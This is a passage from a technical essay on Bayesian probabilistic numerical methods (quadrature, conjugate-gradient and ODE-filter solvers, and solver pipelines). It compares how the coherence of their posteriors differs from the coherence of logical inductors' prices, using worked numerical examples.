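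If the unknown is a single number or a short list of numbers, the user can avoid this problem by working with probability densities. This fails for an unknown function, which has infinitely many degrees of freedom. The posterior gives probability 1 to a set of functions to which the prior gives probability 0, so no reweighting of the prior can produce it. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* therefore defines $\mu^a$ by disintegration, which cuts the prior into slices, one for each possible data value $a$. The slice $\mu^a$ must put all its probability on functions that match $a$, and the average of the slices, with each $a$ weighted by its probability under the prior, must equal the prior.

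For example, in a uniform distribution on a square, each vertical line has area 0, but the distribution along it can still be called uniform, because uniform lines together make up a uniform square. By a standard theorem, such conditional distributions exist under weak conditions. They are determined only up to a set of data values with prior probability 0, so a claim about one particular value $a$ also requires them to vary continuously with $a$, as they do for the normal distributions and linear data used below.

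### Bayesian quadrature

Bayesian quadrature applies this definition to integrals. *Bayesian Quadrature* (Mahsereci and Karvonen, 2026) traces the method's popularity to the 1980s and classifies its many versions by how they model the integrand, infer the integral, and choose where to evaluate the integrand. The usual model is a Gaussian process, a prior under which the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. *Hierarchical Bayesian Quadrature* (2026) uses a Gaussian process with mean zero, which leaves only the covariance function $k(t, t')$ to choose. This function determines how closely the values at $t$ and $t'$ vary together, and it expresses the assumptions about how smooth the integrand is.

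Write $Y$ for the list of values at the $n$ points, before anyone has computed them, and $Q$ for the integral. An integral is a limit of weighted sums of values, so $Q$ and $Y$ are jointly normal. Their distribution depends on the following numbers:

$$K_{ij} = k(t_i, t_j), \qquad z_i = \int k(t, t_i)\,dt, \qquad z_0 = \iint k(t, t')\,dt\,dt' .$$

The matrix $K$ holds the covariances between the values, $z_i$ is the covariance between the integral and the $i$th value, and $z_0$ is the variance of the integral before any evaluation. Now split the integral into two parts:

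$$Q = z^{\top} K^{-1} Y + R .$$

The covariance of the remainder $R$ with $Y$ is $z^{\top} - z^{\top}K^{-1}K = 0$, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Learning that $Y = a$ therefore fixes the first part and reveals nothing about $R$. The posterior for the integral is

$$Q \mid a \;\sim\; N\big(z^{\top}K^{-1}a,\;\; z_0 - z^{\top}K^{-1}z\big).$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the computed values, as in an ordinary quadrature rule. The variance doesn't depend on $a$, so for a fixed prior the posterior standard deviation is the same for every integrand, and the user can work it out before evaluating the function.

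### An example on the unit interval

*Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* works through an example that goes back to Sul'din. The integrand is a function on $[0,1]$ that starts at 0, and the prior is a Wiener process (Brownian motion) with covariance $k(t,t') = \min(t,t')$. Before any evaluation, the integral has mean 0 and variance 1/3.

Suppose the solver evaluates the function once, at $t = 2/3$. Under the prior, this value has variance 2/3, and its covariance with the integral is $\tfrac23 - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac23\right)^2 = \tfrac49$. The weight on the computed value is therefore $\tfrac49 \div \tfrac23 = \tfrac23$, and the posterior variance is

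$$\frac13 - \frac{(4/9)^2}{2/3} = \frac{1}{27} .$$

This is the lowest variance that one evaluation can achieve. Evaluating at the midpoint $t = 1/2$ would give a standard deviation of 0.228 instead of 0.192. The best point lies to the right of the middle because the function's value at 0 is already known and the variance of Brownian motion increases with $t$.

With $n$ evaluations, the best points are $t_i = 2i/(2n+1)$, and the posterior is a normal distribution with

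$$\text{mean} = \frac{2\,(a_1 + \dots + a_n)}{2n+1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{3\,(2n+1)^2}.$$

Given the values, the average Brownian path runs in a straight line from each known point to the next and stays level after the last one. The mean is the area under this path, which equals the trapezoidal estimate plus the area of a final rectangle half a step wide. This rectangle raises the weight of the last value to that of the others.

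The variance of the integral comes from the gaps between neighbouring points, which have length $h = 2/(2n+1)$. In each of the $n$ gaps, the Brownian path is fixed at both ends and contributes $h^3/12$. The last stretch, of length $h/2$, has a free end and contributes $h^3/24$. The total is $h^2/12$, the variance in the formula.

Now let the integrand be $t^2$, whose integral is 1/3. The last column below gives the solver's credence in the false claim that the integral exceeds 0.4.

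| Evaluations | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Credence in "greater than 0.4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.296 | 0.192 | 0.295 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.115 | 0.244 |
| 10 | 0.3326 | 0.027 | 0.007 |

The solver can give the false claim a non-negligible probability because its prior omits the formula. For the same reason, after one evaluation it gives a probability of about 6% that the integral is negative, although $t^2$ is never negative. The function $1.5\,t^3$ also equals 4/9 at $t = 2/3$, so the solver returns the same distribution for that function, although the integral of $1.5\,t^3$ is 0.375.

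The user can use the standard deviation to decide when to stop. If she wants it below 0.005, she can calculate from the formula beforehand that she needs 58 evaluations. The standard deviation is a poorer guide to the actual error. For $t^2$, the estimate is too low by exactly $1/(3(2n+1)^2)$, so the standard deviation is about 5 times the error after one evaluation and 36 times after ten. This is because the prior models the integrand as a jagged Brownian path, and a smooth function like $t^2$ is easier to integrate.

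Rescaling the prior changes the error estimate but not the integral estimate, because multiplying $k$ by a constant $c$ multiplies the variance by $c$ and leaves the weights unchanged. With $c = 1/100$, the standard deviation after two evaluations is 0.0115, less than the actual error of 0.0133. Hennig and colleagues describe this as a one-to-many relationship, in which many priors give the same estimate as one classical method but different uncertainties. Whether to believe a stated error therefore depends on how well the prior is calibrated.

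The same calculation gives a posterior for the integral $F$ from the introduction. With seven points one unit apart, including both ends, there are six gaps of length 1, so the variance is 6/12 and the standard deviation is 0.71. With thirteen points, the standard deviation is 0.35. The solver's answers are therefore $1.755 \pm 0.71$ and $1.207 \pm 0.35$, and the true value of 1.143 lies within one standard deviation of both. The solver's credence that $F$ is greater than 1.2 falls from 0.78 with seven points to 0.51 with thirteen.

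### Linear systems

A linear system $Mx = b$ is a different kind of problem, because the user already has the complete matrix $M$ and vector $b$. The solution $x$ follows by algebra, but there may be billions of unknowns. *A Bayesian Conjugate-Gradient Method* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2018) puts a normal prior on $x$ and conditions it on a few combinations of the equations. Each combination weights the equations by a vector $s_i$, called a search direction, and gives the datum $s_i^{\top}Mx = s_i^{\top}b$. These data are linear in $x$, so the posterior is again normal, and the derivation is the same as for integrals.

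Two equations are enough to show how this works:

$$2u + v = 2, \qquad u + 3v = 1 .$$

The solution is $u = 1$, $v = 0$. Suppose the prior makes $u$ and $v$ independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the solver uses only the first equation. The posterior mean is $u = 0.8$, $v = 0.4$, with standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.89. The two unknowns are perfectly correlated because every remaining possibility lies on the line $2u + v = 2$. The posterior mean is the point on that line closest to the prior mean. The variances add up to 2 before the calculation and 1 after it, and the second equation would reduce them to 0. Cockayne and colleagues prove the general result that, in units set by the prior, the total variance after $m$ independent search directions in a system with $d$ unknowns is $d - m$.

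Conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method from 1952, also fits this scheme. If $M$ is symmetric and positive definite, and the prior covariance is the inverse of $M$, the posterior mean equals the conjugate gradient estimate when both use the same search directions. This prior is awkward because anyone who knew the inverse of $M$ could already solve the system. The inverse cancels out of the posterior mean but not out of the posterior variance, so computing the error bars requires the inverse that the method avoids computing.

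The posterior formula also assumes that the user fixed the search directions in advance, but conjugate gradients starts in the direction $b - Mx_0$, where $x_0$ is the initial guess. This direction depends on the solution, since $b = Mx$. A solver that uses it but conditions as if it had been fixed does not account for the information the direction contains about $x$, so it is only approximately Bayesian.

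### Differential equations

An ordinary differential equation $x'(t) = f(t, x(t))$ gives the slope of an unknown curve in terms of the time and the curve's current height. The user knows the starting value $x(0)$ and wants the rest of the curve, or its value at a later time. The choice of information operator isn't obvious, because the solver can compute $f$ at any point but the points on the curve are unknown.

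Tronarp, Kersting and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Solutions To Ordinary Differential Equations As Non-Linear Bayesian Filtering*, use the mismatch between the two sides of the equation, which is zero everywhere on the true curve. Their solver, an ODE filter, imposes this condition at finitely many times:

$$A(x) = \big(x'(t_1) - f(t_1, x(t_1)),\; \ldots,\; x'(t_n) - f(t_n, x(t_n))\big), \qquad a = (0, \ldots, 0).$$

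The data are always zero, so the solver gets its information from the form of $A$, which contains $f$. A filter works through the times in order. At each time, it predicts the curve's height and slope from the prior and the earlier data, checks them against the equation, and corrects its distribution.

The equation $x' = x$ with $x(0) = 1$ has the solution $e^t$, so $x(1) \approx 2.718$. In this example, the solver's prior treats the slope as Brownian motion starting from its known value of 1. Before using the equation at any later time, the solver predicts $x(1) = 2$ with a standard deviation of 0.58. It also predicts $x'(1) = 1$, but the equation requires $x'(1) = x(1)$. Conditioning on that equality changes the mean for $x(1)$ to 2.5 and the standard deviation to 0.5. If the solver also conditions on the equation at $t = 1/2$, the mean becomes 2.658 and the standard deviation 0.256.

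These answers are exact posteriors because $f$ is linear in $x$. If the equation were $x' = x^2$, the condition at $t = 1$ would restrict height and slope to a parabola, and a normal distribution restricted to a parabola is no longer normal. The extended Kalman filter, a common choice for nonlinear equations, keeps the distribution normal by replacing the parabola with a tangent line. *Propagating Model Uncertainty through Filtering-based Probabilistic Numerical ODE Solvers* (2025) therefore gives the normal posterior only as an approximation. Tronarp and colleagues also derive solvers that represent the distribution by weighted samples, so it need not be normal.

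Most earlier solvers for differential equations are only approximately Bayesian for another reason. *A Role for Symmetry in the Bayesian Solution of Differential Equations* (Wang, Cockayne and Oates, 2019) traces this reason back to the first of these solvers, which John Skilling published in 1992. Skilling's solver evaluates $f$ at its current estimate of the curve and treats the result as evidence about the slope of the true curve. In the example, the estimate for $t = 1$ is 2, and $f$ gives a slope of 2 there, but the true slope at $t = 1$ is 2.718. The computed value is therefore not a function of the true solution, so no information operator $A$ could have produced it.

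Skilling used a noise term to account for the mismatch, but a 2014 method by Michael Schober and colleagues removed that term. In the example, a solver that treats the estimated slope of 2 as exact also arrives at a mean of 2.5, but with a standard deviation of 0.29 instead of 0.5. Two methods from 2016 restored the noise term and tied its size to the solver's current uncertainty. Wang and colleagues still do not count them as Bayesian, because these methods also use values of $f$ away from the true curve.

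Another family of solvers adds random noise to each step of a classical method, such as Euler's, which follows the current slope in a straight line. For $x' = x$, Euler's method undershoots at every step, by growing amounts. Wang and colleagues object that independent random errors are a poor model for such structured errors.

They also construct a solver that is exactly Bayesian for a limited class of equations. If an equation has enough symmetry, a change of coordinates turns it into one or more ordinary integrals, which the solver can estimate with Bayesian quadrature. It runs much more slowly than the approximate methods, and they present it as a proof of concept.

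Sampling can handle other equations, but it is exact only in the limit. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* approximates $\mu^a$ by giving more weight to functions whose data come close to $a$, and then tightening the tolerance. One test uses a Painlevé equation, $x'' = x^2 - t$, with conditions at both ends that allow two solutions. Under a normal prior, the posterior had three peaks when the solver had 12 pieces of information. With 22, it concentrated on one of the two solutions, although nothing in the problem favours that one. The authors suspect that the preference came partly from cutting the prior off after 40 terms. When they added the condition that the curve must not rise at the start, the posterior moved to the other solution.

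The same paper lists exactly Bayesian solvers for several other tasks, including Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the lowest point of a function, and solving linear partial differential equations, which govern fields such as temperature or voltage. Approximate methods often take much less computation, so many users have good reason to prefer them. But a chain of approximate solvers need not have a Bayesian interpretation, which matters for coherence.

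### Whether a fixed number can have a distribution

All these methods assign probabilities to quantities that are not random. Hennig and colleagues raise the objection themselves, asking what a distribution over the solution of a linear system could mean if the matrix and the right-hand side are known. Someone who thinks of probability as a tool for separating signal from noise will find no noise in this problem.

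*Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* replies that the true state $x$ is fixed, and that the random variable standing in for it represents incomplete knowledge. Bayesian statisticians use random variables in the same way for the mass of a planet, which is also a fixed number, so if the objection succeeded against solvers, it would also succeed against this use.

The comparison with the planet shows that a fixed number can have a probability distribution, but it doesn't show whose credences the solver's distribution expresses. An astronomer's prior can include everything she knows about the planet, but a user who integrates $t^2$ knows the formula, so she doesn't believe that the integral has a 6% chance of being negative. Hennig and colleagues, whom the later paper cites on this point, answer that the prior belongs to an artificial agent that "we get to design", so its designer may give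 it beliefs that no person holds. On this view, the prior is an engineering decision, and its merit depends on how well the resulting solver performs.

### The best single estimate

Users often need one number instead of a distribution. If the cost of an error is its square, the best number to report is the posterior mean. Suppose the posterior for $Q$ has mean $b$ and variance $v$. The expected cost of reporting $q$ is

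$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q - q)^2\big] = v + (b - q)^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $q = b$. This also explains why so many posterior means turn out to be classical numerical methods. Numerical analysts had already looked for rules with the smallest average squared error under a given prior, and the posterior mean is the solution to that problem.

A random draw $Q'$ from the posterior has a larger expected squared error than the posterior mean. Under the posterior, $Q'$ and $Q$ are independent with the same mean and variance $v$, so the expected squared error of the draw is $v + v = 2v$. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* proves that a draw has exactly twice the average risk of the mean for any loss of this squared form. With two evaluations in the Wiener example, the average squared error is 0.0133 for the mean and 0.0267 for a draw.

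Both figures are averages over functions drawn from the prior. For the single integrand $t^2$, the squared error of the mean is 0.00018, while a draw has an expected squared error of 0.0135, about 76 times as much. The mean is likewise optimal only on average over the prior, and another rule may do better on a particular function.

A user who only wants a point estimate therefore gains nothing from randomising. For other loss functions too, if any update rule achieves the lowest average loss, then so does some classical rule that returns a single number. The best number depends on the loss function, and the user can compute it from the posterior in each case. For example, if underestimating the integral incurs four times as much loss per unit as overestimating it, the best report is the 80th percentile of the posterior. After two evaluations of $t^2$, this percentile is 0.417, while the mean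 is 0.320.

Under squared error, the evaluation points that are best for the posterior mean are also best for a draw from the posterior, because the draw's risk is always twice the mean's. In the Wiener example, choosing later points based on earlier values doesn't reduce the error on average. Under other loss functions, the best points for the mean and for a draw can differ.

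## Coherence: over which questions, and when

Credences can differ in how many claims they are coherent over and in when they become coherent. An inductor's prices come to respect many logical relations long before anyone proves the claims involved, but they never respect all of them on any one day and become coherent over all claims only in the limit. A solver's posterior is coherent over infinitely many quantities after any number of evaluations, provided that all the answers come from the same run. The usual contrast between the two models overlooks the inductor's partial coherence before the limit and treats the solver as coherent about only a single number.

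### The limit of an inductor's prices

An inductor's prices must converge before they can be coherent in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence does. Suppose the price of $\phi$ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader who held at most one share at a time could buy below 40 cents and sell above 60, earning at least 20 cents on each round trip. It would risk little and gain without limit. No efficient trader can do this against an inductor, so the price must have a limit, written $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)$.

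The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution over all worlds consistent with the theory. By a result that Gaifman published in 1964, it is enough to check three conditions: every theorem has price 1, every refutable sentence has price 0, and if the theory proves that $\phi$ and $\psi$ cannot both be true, then

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi \text{ or } \psi) = \mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi) + \mathbb{P}_\infty(\psi).$$

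If prices violated any of these conditions, some trader could make a steady profit. If the price of a theorem settled below \$1, or that of a refutable sentence above \$0, a trader could profit every day, as in the example of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents.

For the addition rule, suppose $\phi$ settles at 30 cents, $\psi$ at 40 cents and "$\phi$ or $\psi$" at 80 cents. Once the published theorems rule out both being true, a trader sells one share of the disjunction and buys one share each of $\phi$ and $\psi$. In every plausible world, the two shares it bought pay exactly what it owes on the share it sold, so it keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trade the next day. If the disjunction settled below 70 cents, the trader would do the reverse.

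This last trade works even if nobody ever settles $\phi$ or $\psi$, so the limiting prices are coherent about undecidable sentences too. If $\phi$ provably implies $\psi$, then the limiting price of $\phi$ is no higher than that of $\psi$.

Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement on its own. A reasoner could give probability 1 to both "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" until the program halts, then correct herself, and still be coherent in the limit. Abram Demski had already published an algorithm in 2012 that is coherent in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues think their own is appealing mainly because its prices become reasonable early.

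### Relations that prices respect before the proofs arrive

Since the program prg from the earlier example always outputs 0, 1 or 2, exactly one of the three sentences "prg($n$) = 0", "prg($n$) = 1" and "prg($n$) = 2" is true for each $n$. Provability induction does not apply to any of the three separately, since none is true for every $n$. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their prices on day $n$ add up correctly:

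$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Big[\mathbb{P}_n(\text{“prg}(n)=0\text{”}) + \mathbb{P}_n(\text{“prg}(n)=1\text{”}) + \mathbb{P}_n(\text{“prg}(n)=2\text{”})\Big] = 1 .$$

The proof again constructs a trader. When the prices sum to less than $1-\varepsilon$, the trader buys one share of each sentence and waits until exactly one of them is true in every plausible world, when its holdings are worth a dollar. When the prices sum to more than $1+\varepsilon$, it sells one share of each. The trader profits from the relation between the sentences without having to predict the output, so it can place the order on day $n$ even if prg($n$) runs for a billion days.

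A more general theorem, affine coherence, covers every linear relation between truth values. Let

$$A_n = c_n + \alpha_{n,1}\,\phi_{n,1} + \dots + \alpha_{n,k}\,\phi_{n,k}$$

be a weighted sum of sentences that an efficient program can write down for each $n$. The number of sentences, $k$, may vary with $n$, and the weights may depend continuously on market prices. The sum has a value $\mathbb{W}(A_n)$ in each world, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and a price $\mathbb{P}_n(A_n)$ on day $n$. If the weights have bounded total size, then

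$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\inf_{\mathbb{W}}\,\mathbb{W}(A_n) \;\le\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\mathbb{P}_\infty(A_n) \;\le\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\mathbb{P}_n(A_n),$$

where $\mathbb{W}$ ranges over the worlds consistent with the theory. The same holds for upper bounds, with the inequalities reversed. So if $A_n$ is at least 0 in all those worlds, its price on day $n$ is above $-\varepsilon$ for all large $n$.

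Suppose that whenever a second program, helper($n$), returns an error, prg($n$) is 0. The truth value of "prg($n$) = 0" minus that of "helper($n$) = error" is then never negative, so from some day on the inductor prices the first sentence at most slightly below the second. Or suppose that exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, and that it is hard to tell which. The seven prices for group $n$ eventually add up to about 3. If the process later refutes one of the seven and its price drops to 0, the other six must together rise by the same amount.

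The middle term of the inequality implies that if the limiting price of $\phi_n$ is at least that of $\psi_n$ for every $n$, then the prices on day $n$ come to follow that order too. Truth values alone would not give this result, which holds even if the theory decides none of these sentences.

The bound on the weights limits which sums the theorem covers. Suppose a program's output on input $n$ is a whole number from 1 to $n$, and each of $n$ sentences states a different possible output. Exactly one sentence is true, so a coherent reasoner's credences in them add up to 1. But each sentence has weight 1 in this sum, so the total weight grows without limit and the theorem does not apply. Dividing the sum by $n$ brings it within the theorem, which then keeps the average price within $\varepsilon$ of $1/n$. The total could still be off by as much as $\varepsilon n$. The guarantee is therefore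 tight for a small fixed number of sentences, such as three or seven, but loose when the number grows with $n$, as in a lottery whose number of tickets grows with the date.

### No day on which everything fits

All these theorems concern what happens for large enough $n$, but none gives a bound on how large $n$ must be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the criterion cannot provide such a bound. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor remains one after its prices for all sentences on day 23 are set to 0. So for any given day, some logical inductor has incoherent prices on that day and every day before it.

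No computable market, including a logical inductor, can have coherent prices over the whole language on any day. Suppose that one day's prices were coherent given the axioms of arithmetic. The sentences priced at exactly \$1 would then form a consistent theory that includes arithmetic, and a computer could decide whether any sentence belonged to it by looking up the price. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no such theory exists. The algorithm from the existence proof is incoherent for a simpler reason, since each day it prices only a finite set of sentences and leaves every theorem outside that set at 0.

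An inductor is therefore approximately coherent on finite days in the sense that, for each efficiently generated pattern of relations, its prices fit the pattern from some unknown day on. That day differs between patterns, and on any given day it is still to come for infinitely many of them.

### One prior, many quantities

A Bayesian solver's coherence extends beyond the single quantity of interest $Q$ in its definition. In the formula $B(\mu,a) = Q_{\#}\,\mu^a$, the conditioned prior $\mu^a$ does not depend on $Q$. Someone who has evaluated $t^2$ at $t = 2/3$ can therefore push the same conditioned prior through any number of quantities, and all the resulting probabilities come from one distribution.

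With the Wiener prior from the earlier example, that single evaluation gives a posterior mean of $18/216$ for the integral from 0 to ½, $46/216$ for the integral from ½ to 1, and $64/216$ for the whole, which is the sum of the two halves. The variances are also consistent, because the posterior includes the covariance between the halves. The halves have variances 0.0182 and 0.0136 and covariance 0.0026, so their sum has variance $0.0182 + 0.0136 + 2 \times 0.0026 = 0.0370$, which matches the variance of the whole integral, 1/27. The same distribution gives a probability that the function exceeds 1 somewhere, or that the integral over the right half is larger than the integral over the left. All these credences obey the laws of probability exactly, regardless of the number of evaluations.

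The solver's coherence covers infinitely many quantities, but not the relations that follow from the formula $t^2$. The solver therefore keeps its 6% credence that the integral is negative, whereas an inductor over a theory that defines integrals must eventually drive its credence in that claim to 0.

Coherence of this kind is also not evidence of accuracy. A solver that joins the known points with straight lines, and is certain that the function is exactly that zigzag, is coherent about every quantity but wrong about nearly all of them. It is coherent because it derives all its answers from one distribution over functions, which it can do without being Bayesian.

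### Where separate runs disagree

Solvers become incoherent when a user runs them separately and believes all the results. One example uses $t^2$ again, with three runs under the Wiener prior and one interior point per run.

- The run for the whole integral evaluates the function at 2/3 and returns a mean of $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac49 = \tfrac{64}{216}$.
- The run for the left half evaluates at 1/3 and returns $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac19 = \tfrac{8}{216}$.
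- The run for the right half uses the value at ½, which is ¼, evaluates at 5/6, and returns $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac13\left(\tfrac{25}{36} - \tfrac14\right) = \tfrac{59}{216}$.

The means for the two halves add up to $67/216$. Suppose the user treats each mean as a fair price for a contract that pays the value of the corresponding integral in dollars. A trader buys the contract on the whole integral for $64/216$ and sells the contracts on the two halves for $67/216$. The contract payments cancel whatever the function is, so the trader keeps $3/216 = 1/72$ of a dollar, about 1.4 cents, without needing to know that the true integral is $72/216$.

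Each run is coherent by itself, but the runs conflict because they used different values of the function, so the three answers are not based on the same information. If the user conditions one prior on all the values, at 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6, the estimates become $10.5/216$ for the left half, $58/216$ for the right half and $68.5/216$ for the whole, and the trader can no longer profit.

Using the same points in every run closes this particular gap but can leave another. Suppose a user runs the one-point solver on two functions $f$ and $g$, on their sum and on their difference, always at $t = 2/3$ and with the same prior. The estimates agree, since the estimate for $f+g$ is the sum of the other two. But the posterior variance does not depend on the integrand, so all four runs report a variance of 1/27. For any two uncertain quantities $X$ and $Y$, the laws of probability require

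$$\mathrm{Var}(X+Y) + \mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

Here the left side is 2/27 and the right side is 4/27. A trader can profit from the difference using contracts that pay the square of an integral. The trader buys the contracts on $f+g$ and $f-g$, sells two each on $f$ and $g$, and makes a certain profit of 2/27 of a dollar. The mistake is to give $f$, $g$ and $f+g$ the same prior as if they were unrelated.

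Xi, Briol and Girolami (2018), in *Bayesian Quadrature for Multiple Related Integrals*, put one joint prior on all the functions. They observe that users often integrate functions one at a time even when they know the functions are related, which is unprincipled from a Bayesian point of view because it ignores available information. Their prior gives a covariance for every pair of values, whether from the same function or different ones. The posterior for $D$ integrals is then a $D$-dimensional joint normal distribution, and a value of one function can influence the estimate for another.

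Suppose $f$ and $g$ each have the Wiener prior, with a correlation of 0.9 between their values at any given $t$. The solver evaluates $f = t^2$ at $t = 2/3$ and does not evaluate $g$. It estimates the integral of $f$ at 0.296, as before, and the integral of $g$ at $0.9 \times 0.296 = 0.267$. The standard deviation for $g$ falls from 0.58 to 0.31. This is useful when $f$ is a fast approximation to a slow engineering model $g$, one of the cases on which Xi and colleagues test the method. They also test it on a problem from computer graphics, where a program has to calculate many related integrals to light a scene.

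With $N$ evaluations of each of the $D$ functions, the computation required for the joint calculation generally grows as $N^3D^3$, compared with $DN^3$ for $D$ separate runs. It can fall to about $N^3 + D^3$ if the prior covariance is a product of one factor for the position $t$ and another for the pair of functions, and the user evaluates every function at the same points. In that case, the factor for the pair of functions cancels out of the posterior means, so each estimate is the same as in a separate run. The user gains only correct covariances between the answers, which is all that coherence requires.

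A normal prior can also express only some relations between functions. It can build in $h = f + g$ exactly, by making $h$ perfectly correlated with the sum, but not $g = f^2$, because the square of a normally distributed value is not normal. An inductor's affine coherence has a similar bias towards linear relations, but these relations hold between the truth values of sentences, and the sentences themselves can describe squares as easily as sums.

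The same problem affects linear systems $Mx = b$ that share the matrix $M$. Cockayne and colleagues' solver puts a prior on the solution $x$, so each new right-hand side $b$ requires a fresh run. Hennig's earlier approach puts the prior on the inverse matrix $M^{-1}$ instead. Every solution is the product of $M^{-1}$ and a known vector, so one posterior for the inverse gives consistent answers for all right-hand sides. Cockayne and colleagues still prefer a prior on $x$, because people can reason about a solution more easily than about the entries of an inverse matrix.

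The matrix may also change, for instance when a statistician tries different settings of a model and has to solve a new system for each. Hegde and Cockayne (2025), in *Learning to Solve Related Linear Systems*, treat the solution as a function of the setting. They fit a Gaussian process to information from the earlier solves, which gives a mean and covariance for the next solution before work on it begins. In their experiments, this helped with the search for good settings. Their aim is speed, but linking the runs through one prior also removes a source of incoherence.

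### Pipelines of solvers

Many calculations pass the output of one solver to another. A heart model, for example, combines ordinary and partial differential equations, and a program has to solve all of them approximately to produce a number that a doctor can use. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* shows when such a pipeline gives the same answer as a single Bayesian solver with one prior and all the data.

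The method starts by drawing the pipeline as a dependence graph. Each node is a piece of information, either raw data or a solver's output, and arrows run from a solver's inputs to its output. If an integral is split into halves, arrows run from the function values on the left to the left integral, from those on the right to the right integral, and from both integrals to their sum.

Number the pieces of information $Y_1, \ldots, Y_J$ so that inputs come before outputs. The prior has to satisfy the following condition for every $Y_j$ that a solver computes:

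$$Y_j \;\perp\; \{\text{earlier } Y\text{s that are not inputs to } Y_j\} \;\big|\; \{\text{inputs to } Y_j\}.$$

The symbol $\perp$ stands for independence. The condition is that, once a solver's inputs are given, nothing else from earlier in the pipeline carries further information about its output. The raw data need not be independent of one another. The paper calls a prior that meets this condition "coherent" for the pipeline, a different sense from the one in the betting argument. Its central theorem on pipelines is that if the prior is coherent in this sense and every solver in the pipeline is Bayesian, the pipeline as a whole is Bayesian.

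The theorem holds because, when its condition is met, each solver reaches the same distribution from its own inputs as it would by conditioning on everything upstream. Combining these distributions along the arrows therefore gives the joint posterior of all the quantities. A program can draw a random value from each solver's posterior, feed it to the next solver, and collect the final values.

The condition shows what went wrong with the two halves of $t^2$. The left run used only the value at 1/3, while the right run also had the value at ½. Under the Wiener prior, the value at ½ carries information about the left integral too, because it fixes where the path from 1/3 has to end. If the program gives this value to both runs, the left estimate becomes $10.5/216$, the right estimate stays at $59/216$, and their sum is $69.5/216$, which is what one solver returns from the values at 1/3, ½ and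 5/6. The runs don't need to share anything else, since a Brownian path after ½ depends on its past only through its height at ½. Two computers can then work on the two halves in parallel without losing any information.

With a smoother prior, the program has to pass on the slope at the midpoint as well as the height. Suppose the slope of the function is a Brownian motion, and both height and slope start at 0. For $t^2$, if the solver is given the height of ¼ at the midpoint, its expected slope there is 0.75 and its estimate of the integral over the right half is 0.219. If it is also given the height of 1/16 at $t = ¼$, the expected slope rises to 0.857 and the estimate to 0.232. The true slope is 1 and the true integral is 0.292. A value from inside the left half thus changes the estimate for the right half even though both runs use the same midpoint height, so the condition fails if the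 program passes on only the height. In general, if the $s$th derivative is a Brownian motion, the program has to pass on the height and the first $s$ derivatives.

The theorem does not cover pipelines that contain approximate solvers, including most of the solvers for differential equations in the previous section. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* includes an industrial example that does not fully meet the theorem's conditions. Engineers monitor the liquid in an opaque separating tank by passing currents between electrodes on its wall. The laboratory data came from a perspex tank with eight electrodes, into which the experimenters had injected a salt solution. At each moment, a Bayesian solver with 119 evaluation points estimated the voltages. Its output was used to estimate where the salt was, and that estimate became the starting point for the next moment. Including the solver's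 uncertainty widened the final distribution. But the program approximated that distribution with 500 weighted samples, so the pipeline is Bayesian only if one ignores the error this introduces.

### The cost of coherence

To check its prices on a finite list of formulas for coherence each day before publishing them, a market would have to solve a problem called probabilistic satisfiability. Given $m$ formulas of propositional logic and a price for each, the problem is to decide whether some probability distribution over truth assignments yields those prices.

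Deciding whether the prices of $m$ formulas are coherent is NP-complete, which means that a computer can verify a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method of finding solutions would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. The problem is hard because a price of \$1 on a single formula is coherent exactly if some truth assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether one does is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Verifying a solution is quick because if any probability distribution over truth assignments yields the $m$ prices, then so does one that mixes at most $m+1$ assignments, and a computer can check such a short list.

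A reasoner who cares only about propositional coherence can achieve it with little computation. She picks one truth assignment at random and prices each formula at \$1 if the assignment makes it true and \$0 if it makes it false. Her prices are perfectly coherent but worthless. The task becomes harder when the prices must also fit the theorems published so far, because she then has to find an assignment that makes all of them true. An inductor does not carry out this search every day, because the criterion requires it to correct only violations that some efficient trader could keep finding and exploiting.

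Solvers achieve coherence with little computation because the quantities they usually handle are linear. A Gaussian process on a function automatically gives the correct joint distribution for its values, slopes and integrals, because these are linearly related and linear operations preserve normality. Conditioning on $n$ values takes about $n^3$ arithmetic steps. For a claim such as "the function is never negative", the posterior still fixes a coherent probability, but estimating it may take a lot of sampling.

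This coherence depends on treating the results of the solver's own arithmetic as certain. The posterior mean for an integral is $z^{\top}K^{-1}a$, and computing it requires solving a system of $n$ linear equations. Even the solver for linear systems by Cockayne and colleagues has to solve a smaller linear system, with one equation for each search direction, and they assume exact arithmetic throughout. Before the calculation, "the third entry of $K^{-1}a$ is greater than 0.2" is an uncertain claim about the output of a program. An inductor assigns this claim a probability, as it does any other sentence, but a solver does not.

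For large data sets, $n^3$ steps are too many, so programs replace the exact posterior with an approximation. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, object that people then treat the usual approximations as exact, ignoring the error they introduce. One popular method, which summarises the data by a small set of representative points, can underestimate uncertainty wherever those points are far from the data.

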